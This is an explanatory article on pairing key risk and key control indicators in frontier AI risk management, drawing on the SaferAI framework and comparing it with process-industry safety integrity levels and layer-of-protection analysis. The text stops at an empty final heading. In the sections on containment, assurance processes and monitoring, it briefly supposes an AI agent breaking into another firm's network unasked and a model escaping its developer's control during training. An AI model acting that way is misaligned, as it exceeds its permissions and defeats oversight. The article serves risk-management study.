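# Pairing key risk indicators with key control indicators in frontier AI risk management

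## Risk indicators, control indicators and risk tolerance

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards against that risk work. Both terms come from banking and general business. Some researchers now propose pairing the two in the management of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Once a model's KRI reached a set threshold, the developer would have to show that a matching KCI met its own threshold, and halt development if it could not. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), released in February 2025 by researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI, gives the fullest account of the idea.

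A very capable model behind strong safeguards may put the public at less risk than a weaker model behind poor ones, so a company can't decide whether to release a model by measuring only its capabilities or only its safeguards. For example, if a language model could help a criminal group break into companies and hold their data to ransom, its developer would need to find out both how dangerous the model is and how much protection it needs.

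### Why a test score is not yet a risk

The developer would start with dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that would help someone intending harm. For hacking, the usual test is a benchmark such as Cybench, a fixed set of cybersecurity tasks. The score is the share of tasks the model solves.

That falls short of what evaluators want to know. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes the ideal experiment for a different danger, weapons of mass destruction. Researchers would give determined people without expertise some time, money and the model, and see whether they built the weapon more often than a control group without the model. Evaluators can't run that experiment, or an equivalent one with two teams of extortionists, so they use approximations. They can set laboratory tasks that copy the hardest parts of the job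 with harmless materials. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model, learn from the transcripts where help matters most, and build quick automated tests from them. Or they can ask the model questions about the subject. Simple tests of this sort were the most common when Karnofsky wrote.

A model that fails a test easier than the real crime probably cannot help much with the crime itself, but a pass does not show that it can. A failure may be misleading, because better prompting, further training or extra tools might have brought out an ability that the testers missed. A pass can also mislead if the model had memorised similar tasks. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with safeguards introduced when tests suggest that a model is close to the dangerous capability, before it clearly has it.

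Even perfect tests would measure capability rather than risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Both depend on facts outside the model, such as how many criminals there are, how skilled and willing they are, and how well their targets have prepared. A model with the same test score is less dangerous when only a hundred vetted customers can use it than when anyone can buy access. In a footnote to the forum summary of its framework, SaferAI grants that a fully adequate threshold would combine capability with the conditions of deployment, including how many copies of the model could be running, but it leaves these conditions out for simplicity.

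A risk model connects a score to a risk. It is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, with an estimated probability at each step. Campos and colleagues give an example close to the ransom case. A structured survey of experts could establish which cybersecurity task an AI model would need to be able to do to raise the probability that a cybercrime group gets malware running inside an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. Scores on tasks chosen this way would correspond to a real-world change in risk, unlike scores on an ordinary benchmark.

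### Risk tolerance and the two thresholds

A risk tolerance states how much risk is too much, and someone has to set it before the indicators can guide a decision. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as probability times severity per unit of time, such as the yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a numerical probability for a scenario described in words, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Koessler and colleagues express theirs as a limit on how much AI may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Both versions count only the harm that AI causes, which matters for cybercrime because it is common even without AI.

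Other industries have long used such figures. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur with a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A regulator set the aviation figure. Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the figure for AI too, and that companies should state their own in the meantime.

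A risk tolerance, such as "no more than a 1% chance a year of $500 million in damage", is different from a capability threshold. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards, such as "solves 60% of the benchmark". One can change without the other. If companies got much better at restoring their data after an attack, the same level of ability would do less harm, so the capability threshold could rise while the risk tolerance stayed the same.

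In SaferAI's vocabulary, a capability threshold is the most important kind of KRI threshold, but a developer can also watch for signals outside the company, such as a rise in the criminal use of language models or new tools that make an existing model more effective. A KCI, by contrast, might be a score on a benchmark of jailbreaks (ways of wording a request that get a model to ignore its restrictions) or a monthly count of conversations in which a jailbreak worked.

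Campos and colleagues illustrate a full pair with an explicitly fictional example. If a model reaches 60% on Cybench, its developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% a year. The score is the KRI, the security level is the KCI, and the limit on risk is the tolerance that links them.

Pre-safeguard risk, which risk managers call inherent risk, is the estimated risk if the model were available with no safeguards. Residual risk is what remains with the safeguards in place, and it has to stay under the tolerance. In the ransom case, if the pre-safeguard risk of the $500 million loss were 4% a year and the tolerance 1% (both invented numbers), the safeguards would have to remove at least three quarters of the risk. The KCI threshold would then be the safeguard test result that gives good grounds for believing they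 remove that much.

### Deployment safeguards, containment and assurance processes

The safeguards themselves come in kinds that fail in different ways, and SaferAI wants a separate KCI for each.

*Deployment safeguards* apply to the use of a model that people can already access. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they filter its inputs and outputs and check who their customers are. If a member of the criminal group opens an account and asks for help with an intrusion, these measures have to stop him.

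*Containment* covers the case in which the group steals the model instead of using it through an account. Karnofsky explains that refusal training doesn't help in this case, because anyone who has the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it up) may be able to undo the training. Containment measures therefore include isolated storage for the weights, strict lists of permitted software, and programmes against insider threats. Containment also means keeping an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer, inside the environment where it has permission to act.

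The fictional Cybench pair looks incomplete because its KCI is a security level for protecting model weights against theft, and a criminal with an ordinary account can misuse the model without stealing its weights. A real version would also need a deployment target.

*Assurance processes* address a problem that appears only with more capable models. While a model keeps failing the tests, its developer can argue that it is unable to do serious harm. Once it passes them, Campos and colleagues argue, capability evaluations can no longer show that the risk is absent, and the developer needs positive evidence that a model which could cause harm will not. In the hacking case, an agent on a routine IT job might break into another firm's network although nobody asked it to, which screening customers would not prevent. Candidate methods include formal verification and interpretability research, which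 tries to work out what goes on inside a network. A KCI for interpretability might be the percentage of a network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer to a given standard. But as of early 2025, according to the same paper, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gives high guarantees for large language models. The framework asks developers for credible plans instead, so the KCI in this category is mostly a placeholder.

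### Where the pairing came from

Bank risk managers used KRIs and KCIs well before AI companies did. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), guidance from a professional body, defines a KRI as a metric of exposure to a given risk at a given time and gives staff turnover and the number of phishing attacks as examples. It defines a KCI as a metric of how far a control meets its objectives, such as the number of network access rights not reviewed within the set period.

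The Institute adds that the distinction is largely conceptual. Its example is the number of financial trades that the other party has not yet confirmed. This number is a KCI for the team that confirms trades, because it measures unfinished work, but a KRI for the team that later settles them, because unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail. *Six steps for preventive KRIs*, an article for risk practitioners, goes further and treats any failing KCI as inherently a KRI.

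The ambiguity has carried over to AI. SaferAI's forum summary gives the percentage of jailbroken interactions as an example of a KRI, while the framework itself lists a very similar count under KCIs. This overlap is harmless in a bank, where the same figure can appear on two dashboards, but it could do damage in an if-then pair. A company that used the jailbreak rate as both the KRI and the KCI would be checking a measure of its safeguards against the same measure.

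General business added the practice of choosing a response in advance. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010), written for the American accounting bodies' joint committee COSO, describes a chain of buffet restaurants that monitors petrol prices because families who spend more on fuel eat out less. Managers set the trigger levels and the action for each one in advance. However, the action is a change in marketing, and the example includes no measured standard that a safeguard must meet before business continues.

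That element came from AI policy. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed, among good practices, setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific mitigations at each one, and being ready to pause if those mitigations were not in place. Karnofsky gave the idea its common name, the if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place. In his main example, if a model can coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, then a determined person must "reliably fail" to get such advice from the deployed model, and theft of the weights must be "highly unlikely". Part of the appeal is political, since people who expect the capability next year can sign the same commitment as people who never expect it, who think it will require little beyond the testing.

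But "reliably" and "highly unlikely" have no numbers attached, and the if-then form doesn't show where to put the tripwire. Koessler and colleagues had addressed that question a few months before Karnofsky's paper. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds (their term for tolerances), use risk models to find the capabilities at which risk would cross them, and rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds for decisions. Without a common measure of risk, they argued, a company may accept far more danger from one capability than from another without noticing. It may also rationalize a risk as acceptable after the fact. But they wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and a binding limit rewards whoever produces the lowest estimate.

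Chow (2024) reported in *Time* that xAI came out worst in SaferAI's first ratings of AI companies, released in October 2024. SaferAI faulted the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for having no defined risk tolerance, no quantitative or even semi-quantitative risk assessment, and no systematic search for risks. SaferAI's 2024 post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that a company that chooses a capability threshold has also chosen a risk tolerance, whether or not it realises this. The post imagines two people arguing over whether a given set of safeguards is enough. One fears a disaster with over a million deaths. The other puts the probability at about 5% and finds that acceptable, so further testing of the model would not settle their argument.

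The same post proposes pairs of "(capability thresholds ; mitigation objectives)" that keep risk under a quantitative tolerance. The pairing was therefore published in 2024, and Koessler and colleagues had come close to it that June, when they suggested designing capability thresholds and the corresponding safety measures together to keep risk below a limit. SaferAI's post does not use the terms KRI and KCI, which seem to have been first applied to the idea in the framework of February 2025. The new terms added a requirement, because an indicator has to be measured, whereas an objective can be just a description. Other assessors soon adopted the terms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), for example, marks companies separately on their KRIs and their KCIs.

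Risk estimates are still unreliable, which was the concern Koessler and her co-authors raised, and Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously demonstrate that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance. SaferAI responds that early risk estimates for nuclear reactors were also poor, and that publishing them drew the criticism that improved them. This is a good reason to start making estimates, but a weaker reason to base decisions about whether to sell a model on the first ones.

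Even after pairing the indicators, the developer of the hacking model still has to work out how large the control target needs to be, since the three quarters in the example came from an invented 4%. It also has to establish whether anyone can tell if the safeguards have met that target.

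## How the 2025 SaferAI framework pairs the two thresholds

In the procedure Campos and colleagues propose, a developer first decides how much risk is too much and divides that amount among the model's dangerous capabilities. It then works out how each capability could lead to harm and picks the test scores that will count as warnings. The developer sets the control target, which is how well its safeguards must work, only after these steps. A company that started from its existing safeguards would be tempted to declare them sufficient.

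### From a tolerance to a warning level

Campos and colleagues define the risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. "Aggregate" is awkward because, in the absence of a regulator, they ask each company to set its own tolerance. If five companies each kept the yearly chance of a $500 million loss just under 1%, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one such loss would be almost 5%. Each company's tolerance would have to be a share of society's, and it is hard to see how the companies could agree on the shares by themselves. Campos and colleagues do ask companies to consult the public and any regulators, and to justify departures from other industries' norms, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis.

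Inside a company, the risk tolerance works as a budget, which the developer divides among capabilities according to their expected benefits, the company's priorities and the model's purpose. For example, a developer that wants to improve coding gives cyber misuse a larger share, because better coding also brings scenarios of AI-enabled cyberattack. Suppose the developer in the ransom case has a tolerance of 1% a year and assigns 0.7 percentage points to ransom attacks and 0.3 to large-scale fraud. Its safeguards must then reduce the hypothetical 4% risk of ransom attacks to 0.7%, which means removing more than four fifths of the risk instead of three quarters. Each additional dangerous capability makes the targets for the others stricter.

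This is simple as long as every entry has the same unit. SaferAI expects the units to differ, with economic damage for cyber risks and casualties for biological ones, and gives no rate for converting between them. A developer would probably need a separate budget for each kind of harm.

The developer next lists the risks that its risk model will cover. It takes known risks from published taxonomies, and may leave one out only if scientists agree that it is negligible or doesn't apply. It looks for unknown risks through open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe the model without a fixed list of dangers. For example, a developer that assumed a model could help with a biological weapon only through knowledge from its training might find that the model can also use long documents that a user pastes in.

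For the most severe and probable risks, the developer maps the steps to harm using two techniques from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree traces what could follow from an initiating event, while a fault tree works back from the harm to the failures that could produce it. In the ransom case, a group might get help from the model, find a flaw in a company's software, break in, encrypt the data and the backups, and extract a payment. Experts then estimate the probability of each step.

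Multiplying those probabilities can understate the risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities depend on one another. If a group has a 10% chance of breaking in and a 10% chance of reaching the backups, multiplying gives a 1% chance of both. But a group skilled enough to break in is probably more likely than average to reach the backups too, and if every group that broke in also reached them, the true figure would be 10%. An error of that size could easily outweigh the effect of adding another safeguard.

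The developer can then use the risk model to choose its KRI thresholds. A natural choice for the first is the test score at which the risk would use up its share of the budget, given the safeguards already in place. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also ask for a safety margin, much like Karnofsky's buffer, so the threshold should be somewhat lower. Campos and colleagues want every risk on the list to have a KRI threshold precise enough for the developer to tell when a model is approaching it and when it has crossed it.

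### Any two settle the third

The risk tolerance and the KRI threshold together determine the minimum KCI threshold that keeps the risk under the tolerance. Campos and colleagues call this a three-way relationship, in which setting any two of the quantities determines the third.

In the ransom case, if the whole 1% is available and a score of 60% on the hacking test corresponds to the pre-safeguard risk of 4% a year, a developer that wants to release a model with that score needs safeguards that remove three quarters of the risk. If its best safeguards remove only half, it can release only models whose pre-safeguard risk is 2% or less, which might mean a score of at most 45%. If it releases the 60% model anyway, with safeguards that remove half the risk, it accepts a risk of 2% a year, even if its published tolerance is lower.

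An outsider with a decent risk model could run that last calculation even for a company that publishes no tolerance. Stelling and colleagues argue for explicit tolerances on related grounds, because a fixed reference lets outsiders see when a company later weakens its standards.

The relation holds only if everything else in the risk model stays the same. If criminals become more numerous or access to the model gets wider, the old KCI threshold will be too low even if the score has not changed. The relation also assumes that one number can describe the safeguards. A developer with separate KCIs for misuse and theft can meet the same tolerance with many combinations of the two, since better protection against one allows weaker protection against the other. The tolerance and the KRI threshold then determine which combinations are acceptable, and the developer has to choose among them, presumably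 based on cost.

Campos and colleagues write that, in practice, few safeguards exist against the most consequential risks, so safeguards tend to be fixed and capability is the main thing a developer can vary. The usual if-then wording suggests that safeguards improve after a capability arrives, but the same relation also limits capability when safeguards can't improve. The rule that development stops when a KCI threshold is out of reach follows from this limit.

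A ceiling of this kind would cost a developer revenue, because the skills that help a model find security flaws overlap heavily with the programming skills that the developer sells. The developer would struggle to limit the first without limiting the second. This may be the best argument for starting work on safeguards early, as the framework prescribes, because a developer with better safeguards can allow a more capable model at the same risk tolerance.

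### What a control indicator has to do

In the framework, a KCI threshold gives the developer a measurable sign of whether the safeguards work well enough and sums up the combined effect of several safeguards in one number. The single number helps with planning because a developer can decide how much protection it needs before choosing among filters, identity checks or better refusal training.

The framework's examples are better for checking individual safeguards than for measuring their combined effect. A monthly count of successful jailbreaks would rise as the company gained customers, even if the safeguards were no worse, and it would omit any jailbreaks the company failed to notice. A score on a jailbreak benchmark avoids both problems but covers only the attacks in the benchmark. Neither figure reflects the effect of an identity check that stops a criminal from opening an account.

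For containment, Campos and colleagues would prefer a continuous measure. If none is available, they accept security levels, which grade how hard it would be for different kinds of attackers to steal the model, as long as outside auditors confirm the grade. Their example of an assurance measure, the share of a network that researchers can reverse-engineer, is even harder to use. A developer that understood 90% of a network might have no idea what the remaining 10% did, and Campos and colleagues give no way to convert such a percentage into a probability of harm.

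The three-way relation requires a single number for the safeguards, which is the fraction of pre-safeguard risk that they remove together. None of the suggested indicators is that fraction. Each needs its own model to connect it to the risk, much as a benchmark score does on the KRI side, and the framework gives far more guidance on modelling how attacks succeed than on modelling how safeguards fail.

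### The Cybench pair, restated

The paper works through only one pair to a figure, a fictional example in which a Cybench score of 60% calls for security level 3. The stated aim, to keep "the risk of causing economic damages below $500M below 1% per year", is confusingly worded. Taken literally, it limits the chance of losses smaller than $500 million but not of larger ones, which can't be the intended meaning. Stelling and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the framework, state the same tolerance more clearly in their glossary, as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. It still isn't clear whether the $500 million refers to a single attack or to a year's total, which many small frauds could reach without any one of them being a catastrophe.

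Security level 3 comes from a scale that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, published in 2024. The scale is ordinal, so a higher level means better security, but the scale doesn't measure how much better. Moving from level 2 to level 3 might remove most of the risk of theft, or very little. Deriving "level 3" from "below 1%" would require two estimates that the example doesn't give: the yearly probability that the model's weights are stolen at each level, and the probability that the thieves then use them to cause a $500 million loss.

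The pair also lacks a deployment target. Suppose, for illustration, that of the 4% pre-safeguard risk in the ransom case, 3 points come from criminals with ordinary accounts and 1 point from criminals who steal the weights. Perfect security would still leave a risk of 3% a year, three times the tolerance. When the Future of Life Institute scores companies, it looks for both a containment threshold and a deployment threshold to match each KRI threshold, and gives the two equal weight.

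SaferAI's 2024 post also used a security level as the control. Its example paired security level 4 with ASL-3, one of the "AI safety levels" by which Anthropic grades the dangerous capabilities of its models. SaferAI probably used security levels because there was a published scale for protection against theft but no comparable one for protection against misuse.

Another problem is that the KRI uses Cybench, an ordinary benchmark without the expert-selected tasks that Campos and colleagues themselves recommend. The 60% threshold also doesn't distinguish a model that scores 60% from one that scores 95%, so both need only level 3 unless there is another pair with a higher KRI threshold. A developer with several pairs would have to set each KCI threshold for the most capable model that the pair covers, which scores just below the next KRI threshold, rather than for a model that has only just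 reached the current one.

The two-line illustration leaves out the pieces that would be hardest to supply in a real safety analysis. It would be unfair to hold it to that standard, though, since it is so short and the paper labels it as fictional.

### How much evidence stands behind a pair

Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot show rigorously that a KCI threshold keeps risk under the tolerance. They also write that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how frontier AI would cause harm in the real world, which a developer needs to set either threshold. A developer that followed every step today would therefore have a documented argument for its pair of thresholds, but the argument would rely on expert judgement where measurements are missing.

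In later work, Touzet and colleagues, who again include Campos and Papadatos, still list two tasks for future research, validating mappings from laboratory tests to real-world risk and building models that update as KRIs and KCIs change. Stelling and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of twelve companies and found none that demonstrated that its KRI-KCI pairs kept residual risk below a stated tolerance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) counts the SaferAI framework as one of several independent proposals in a field that notably lacks stable scientific consensus.

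Even rough numbers make criticism more specific. Someone who objects to the Cybench pair can say whether they think the 1% is too high, the estimate of attackers' success is too low, or the confidence in level 3 is misplaced. But critics can do this only if the developer publishes its reasoning, and a pair of thresholds published without its risk model would look more rigorous than it is.

### The register and the timetable

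Once the thresholds exist, the developer chooses safeguards that should meet each KCI threshold and gathers evidence that they do. It records the result in a risk register, a central document that it keeps continuously up to date. SaferAI distinguishes this from the company's risk management policy, which should stay fairly stable. The register has six kinds of entry for each risk. With invented details, the ransom case might look like this:

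| Entry | Ransom case |
|---|---|
| Risk owner | The senior manager answerable for cyber misuse |
| Risk level, for the company's riskiest model | 4% a year before safeguards, 0.8% after |
| KRIs | Score on selected hacking tasks; criminal use of language models elsewhere |
| Safeguard status and KCIs | Filters running; latest jailbreak score; audited security level |
| Mapping from KRIs to KCIs | At a score of 60%: security level 3 and a set jailbreak score, with an expected residual risk of 0.8% |
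| Action plan | Who will raise security to level 4, by when and with what money |

The mapping is the most important part of the pairing. It lists the KRI levels at which particular KCIs become necessary and the residual risk the developer expects at each level. An auditor could compare the expected risk with the risk tolerance and later check whether the measured KCIs still supported that estimate.

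Campos and colleagues place most of this work before the final training run, the long and costly computation that produces the finished model. Some safeguards, especially strong security for the weights, take a long time to build. Work done long before release is also less exposed to commercial pressure, because no launch date depends on the result. SaferAI also tells companies that safety staff can do the work in parallel with capabilities research, so it need not delay the release of a safe product.

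Working this early means predicting what the model will be able to do. The SaferAI framework suggests using scaling laws, which are observed regularities in how performance improves with computing power and model size. A developer could use them to forecast which KRI thresholds its next model is likely to cross and have the matching safeguards ready. Forecasts can be wrong, so the developer still has to test the model repeatedly during training. It should test each time effective computing power has grown by a set proportion, and also at fixed intervals, because better prompts and tools can make a finished model more capable without more training. Testers should aim for an upper bound on the model's capabilities and try as hard as a real attacker would. Independent parties should vet the methods and run their own tests.

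The SaferAI framework calls for monitoring both key risk indicators and key control indicators from training onward, because an AI model could conceivably escape its developer's control while still in training, whereas an aircraft poses most of its danger once it flies. After release, the developer can add indicators closer to actual harm, such as incidents found in its usage logs. A run of real attacks could then trigger new safeguards even if the original risk model had been too optimistic.

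If red teaming during training reveals something unexpected, the developer should revise its risk model and, where necessary, both sets of thresholds. A revision that late could loosen a threshold as easily as tighten one. To guard against loosening, the framework separates the managers who make decisions about a risk from the risk officer who challenges them, and has auditors and a board committee check both.

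The timetable is least convincing about the control indicators. In their summary, Campos and colleagues claim that early preparation leaves only KRI measurement and open-ended red teaming for the period between the start of training and release. Their detailed account of the training phase adds continuous monitoring of KCIs, which is necessary because nobody can test a model's resistance to jailbreaks before the model exists. A developer can build filters and secure its servers a year ahead, but it will find out whether the filters hold up on the new model only close to release, when the commercial pressure that the early start was meant to avoid is strongest.

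## Safety integrity levels and layer-of-protection analysis in the process industries

Engineers at chemical plants already match the strength of their safeguards to the size of a hazard. They estimate how often a dangerous condition would cause an accident if nothing intervened, decide how often they can tolerate that accident, and use the gap to calculate how reliable the protective equipment must be. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the general standard, IEC 61508, in 1998. IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industries, which include chemicals, oil and gas.

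Both standards cover automatic protection, such as a sensor and controller that shut a tank's inlet valve when the pressure gets too high. In *Functional Safety*, a course text for Norwegian engineering students, Lundteigen (2026) writes that many specialists in the 1980s doubted that software belonged in this role. They found programmable controllers less transparent than the relays they knew, harder to verify and too easy to modify, and they worried about faults that could stay hidden for long periods. The standards gave industry a way to use software despite these concerns, all of which also apply to neural networks.

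### Failure on demand and the four levels

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a protective function fails when it is needed. A function with a PFD of 0.005 fails, on average, once in 200 demands, so its risk reduction factor, 1/PFD, is 200. If the dangerous condition arises once a year, this function should cut the resulting accidents to an average of one every 200 years.

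The standards sort protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each function, such as closing the inlet on high pressure, has its own level, rather than the whole plant having one.

| Level | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
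| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

"Low demand" means less than one demand a year on average. For functions that must act more often, or all the time, the standards use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. The figures in the last column are 10,000 times smaller than the PFDs because a year has nearly 10,000 hours.

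A good PFD isn't enough to earn a safety integrity level. Lundteigen points out that the figure leaves out some kinds of failure and depends on uncertain data and models. It works best for random hardware faults, such as a valve that seizes with age. A mistake in the design or software is a systematic fault. Every copy of the product has it, and it causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. In the first edition of IEC 61511, IEC (2003) conceded that engineers can assess many systematic causes only qualitatively.

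Each level therefore also sets requirements for building and maintaining the function, which get stricter from level 1 to level 4. Designers have to follow a documented process for specifying, programming and checking it. They also have to provide enough fault tolerance, usually by duplicating components, for the function to survive the failure of a part. Operators have to run proof tests, periodic checks for hidden faults. The PFD calculation assumes that these tests are done, as *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) notes, so a plant that skips them no longer has the PFD it claims. IEC 61508 also calls for an independent assessment, with assessors further removed from the project at higher levels. Manufacturers usually pay an outside company to certify their products. ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, tells its customers that a function reaches its target level only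 if it meets the criteria for architecture, failure rate and systematic capability.

IEC told plants to avoid, where reasonably practicable, level 4, which requires the lowest failure probabilities, because such performance is so hard to achieve and maintain. It told them to consider a safer process or additional layers instead. A company that still wanted a level 4 function had to demonstrate the failure probability explicitly through analysis and testing, or have both extensive operating experience with the components and enough failure data. According to Lundteigen, some industries exclude level 4 as unrealistic, although railway signalling relies on it. She treats any PFD target below 0.00001 as a reason to redesign the system.

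### Working out how much protection is missing

Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the US Center for Chemical Process Safety, is a common way to find the safety integrity level a function needs. A team that knows the plant takes one accident at a time and lists the events that could start it. For each event, the team multiplies its frequency by the probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) of the layers of protection between the event and the accident.

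Suppose a control valve on a pressurised tank sticks shut once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and that the pressure would then burst the tank. A mechanical relief valve, which opens by itself at high pressure, has a PFD of 0.01. An operator who should hear an alarm and stop the inflow has a PFD of 0.1. The estimated frequency of a burst tank is then:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years

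If the company tolerates only 0.00001 a year, the estimate is ten times the limit, and the tank needs one more layer with a PFD of 0.1 or lower. An automatic shutdown function at level 1 would be enough.

The tolerable frequency applies to the accident, whatever starts it, so the team has to add up the estimated frequencies for all the starting events. If a second fault could also burst the tank 0.1 times a year, and the same two layers protected against it, the total would be 0.0002 a year and the new layer would need a PFD of 0.05. The result also depends on whether each layer deserves its credit. If the alarm took its reading from the same controller that had jammed the valve, the operator might never hear it. Without credit for the operator, the original estimate rises to 0.001 a year, and the new function needs a PFD of 0.01. That is on the border between levels 1 and 2, where Lundteigen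 would choose the stricter level.

The tolerable frequency comes from outside the calculation. Offshore oil and gas companies, for example, often accept losing a main safety function, such as the escape routes, at most once in 10,000 years, and often limit any single cause of that loss to once in 100,000 years. Lundteigen admits that such thresholds are hard to set because each one implies that some deaths are acceptable.

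### Which precautions count as layers

A precaution counts as a protection layer only if it passes four tests, which *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) quotes from the guidance part of IEC 61511. It must be *specific*, so that it prevents or limits one particular hazardous event. It must be *independent*, so that no common cause could disable it along with another claimed layer. It must be *dependable*, meaning its designers have dealt with both random and systematic failures. It must be *auditable*, so that people can regularly check that it still works, for example with a proof test.

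The tests apply to the whole chain of actions that prevents the accident. A high-level alarm on a fuel tank is not a layer by itself, because someone has to respond and equipment has to stop the flow. Chambers and Pearson saw many analyses that described only the detector and the alarm. The other parts also belong in the description and in the PFD.

The plant's ordinary control system runs the process from minute to minute, and accidents often start when it fails. Unless the company has built this system to the safety standard IEC 61511, the standard limits the system's credit to a risk reduction factor below 10, even if a detailed study suggests that it does better.

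### What companies did with the method after Buncefield

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed for about 26 minutes, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded. A task group of regulators and companies then proposed that similar depots use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to work out what protection they needed. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 of the LOPA studies that followed for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator.

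Many of the studies failed to show that their layers were independent, and often the same level gauge or controller seemed to serve more than one layer. One study counted the automatic tank gauge twice, as a possible cause of the accident and as a protection against it. Companies usually gave the gauge and the operator's response a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 each, taken from the standard's example tables without evidence from their own site. Only one of the 15 studies tested how far its conclusion depended on its assumptions.

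One company reduced its estimated risk by a factor of five for staff training and by another factor of two for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Chambers and colleagues rejected both credits, which together had made the accident look ten times less likely. Estimates of the combined frequency of starting events varied even more, from about 0.0002 a year in one study to nearly 12 a year in another. The sites handled different fuels, and the analysts may have counted different things as starting events, but a roughly 50,000-fold gap is hard to explain by real differences between depots.

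Regulators published detailed guidance in December 2009 and asked for new studies. Chambers and Pearson saw some improvement in the supporting evidence but many of the same errors. In one study, an operator read the tank gauge and a colleague checked the reading by dipping the tank. The company gave each of them an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get a combined chance of one in a million. HSE's specialists regard 0.001 as very low even for one operator, and two people who work together are likely to make related mistakes. If the true figure for the first operator was 0.01 and the second check added nothing, the study understated the chance of an error by a factor of 10,000. An engineer at another company said it had always used the same error probabilities but could not say where they came from.

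Some of the mistakes made the estimates too cautious, and most of the 15 studies in the earlier review still recommended new or better automatic shutdown systems. Chambers and colleagues thought this was a good position given the problems they had found. A rough calculation can evidently still show that a layer is missing, but it is much less reliable as proof that the existing layers are enough, which is what three of the 15 studies claimed.

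The depots had advantages that AI developers lack: a published method, a quantitative standard, a regulator that read the results, and equipment that engineers had used for decades. Their studies still contained basic errors about independence, and nobody would have known about the errors if the companies had kept the studies private.

### The plant and the AI pair

SaferAI's pairing has nearly the same parts as a layer-of-protection analysis:

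| Process plant | AI developer |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the accident with no protective layers | Pre-safeguard risk, estimated from the KRI |
| Tolerable frequency | Risk tolerance |
| Combined PFD of all the layers | Leak fraction, the share of pre-safeguard risk that gets through |
| One minus the combined PFD | Control effectiveness |
| Required PFD and integrity level | KCI threshold |
| Proof tests and failure records | KCI measurements |

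In the ransom case, reducing a pre-safeguard risk of 4% a year to a tolerance of 1% requires a risk reduction factor of 4, or a combined PFD of 0.25. A plant engineer would not need even a level 1 function for that. If the tolerance were 0.01% a year, the figure offshore companies apply to their main safety functions, the factor would be 400 and the safeguards together would have to reach level 2. These numbers are invented, but they show how lenient a 1% tolerance looks compared with practice in an industry that handles explosive hazards every day.

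The KRI matches process-industry practice least well. A tank holds about as much energy ten years after construction as when it was new, so engineers can analyse the hazard once and revisit it when they modify the plant. They can also calculate the pressure at which the tank will burst. An AI developer has only a proxy for the danger, and the danger changes with every new model. The developer therefore needs a series of KRI thresholds, whereas a plant might need a single estimate.

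If a developer's KCI were only the share of attacks its filter blocked, it would correspond to the PFD but omit the other requirements of a safety integrity level. To match the full requirement, the developer would also need a documented design process, a second safeguard for when the filter fails, a schedule of repeat tests and an assessor from outside the team. The four crediting tests also apply to AI safeguards. A usage policy that forbids crime would fail the specificity test for much the same reason as staff training at the fuel depot. An input filter and an output filter trained on the same examples might fail the independence test.

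IEC 61511 has a rule similar to the one that stops development when a KCI threshold cannot be met. If operators find a dangerous fault in a protective function that has no backup, they must put the process into a safe state or repair the fault within the time assumed in the PFD calculation. During the repair, temporary measures must reduce the risk by at least as much as the working function did.

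### Applying the standards to AI

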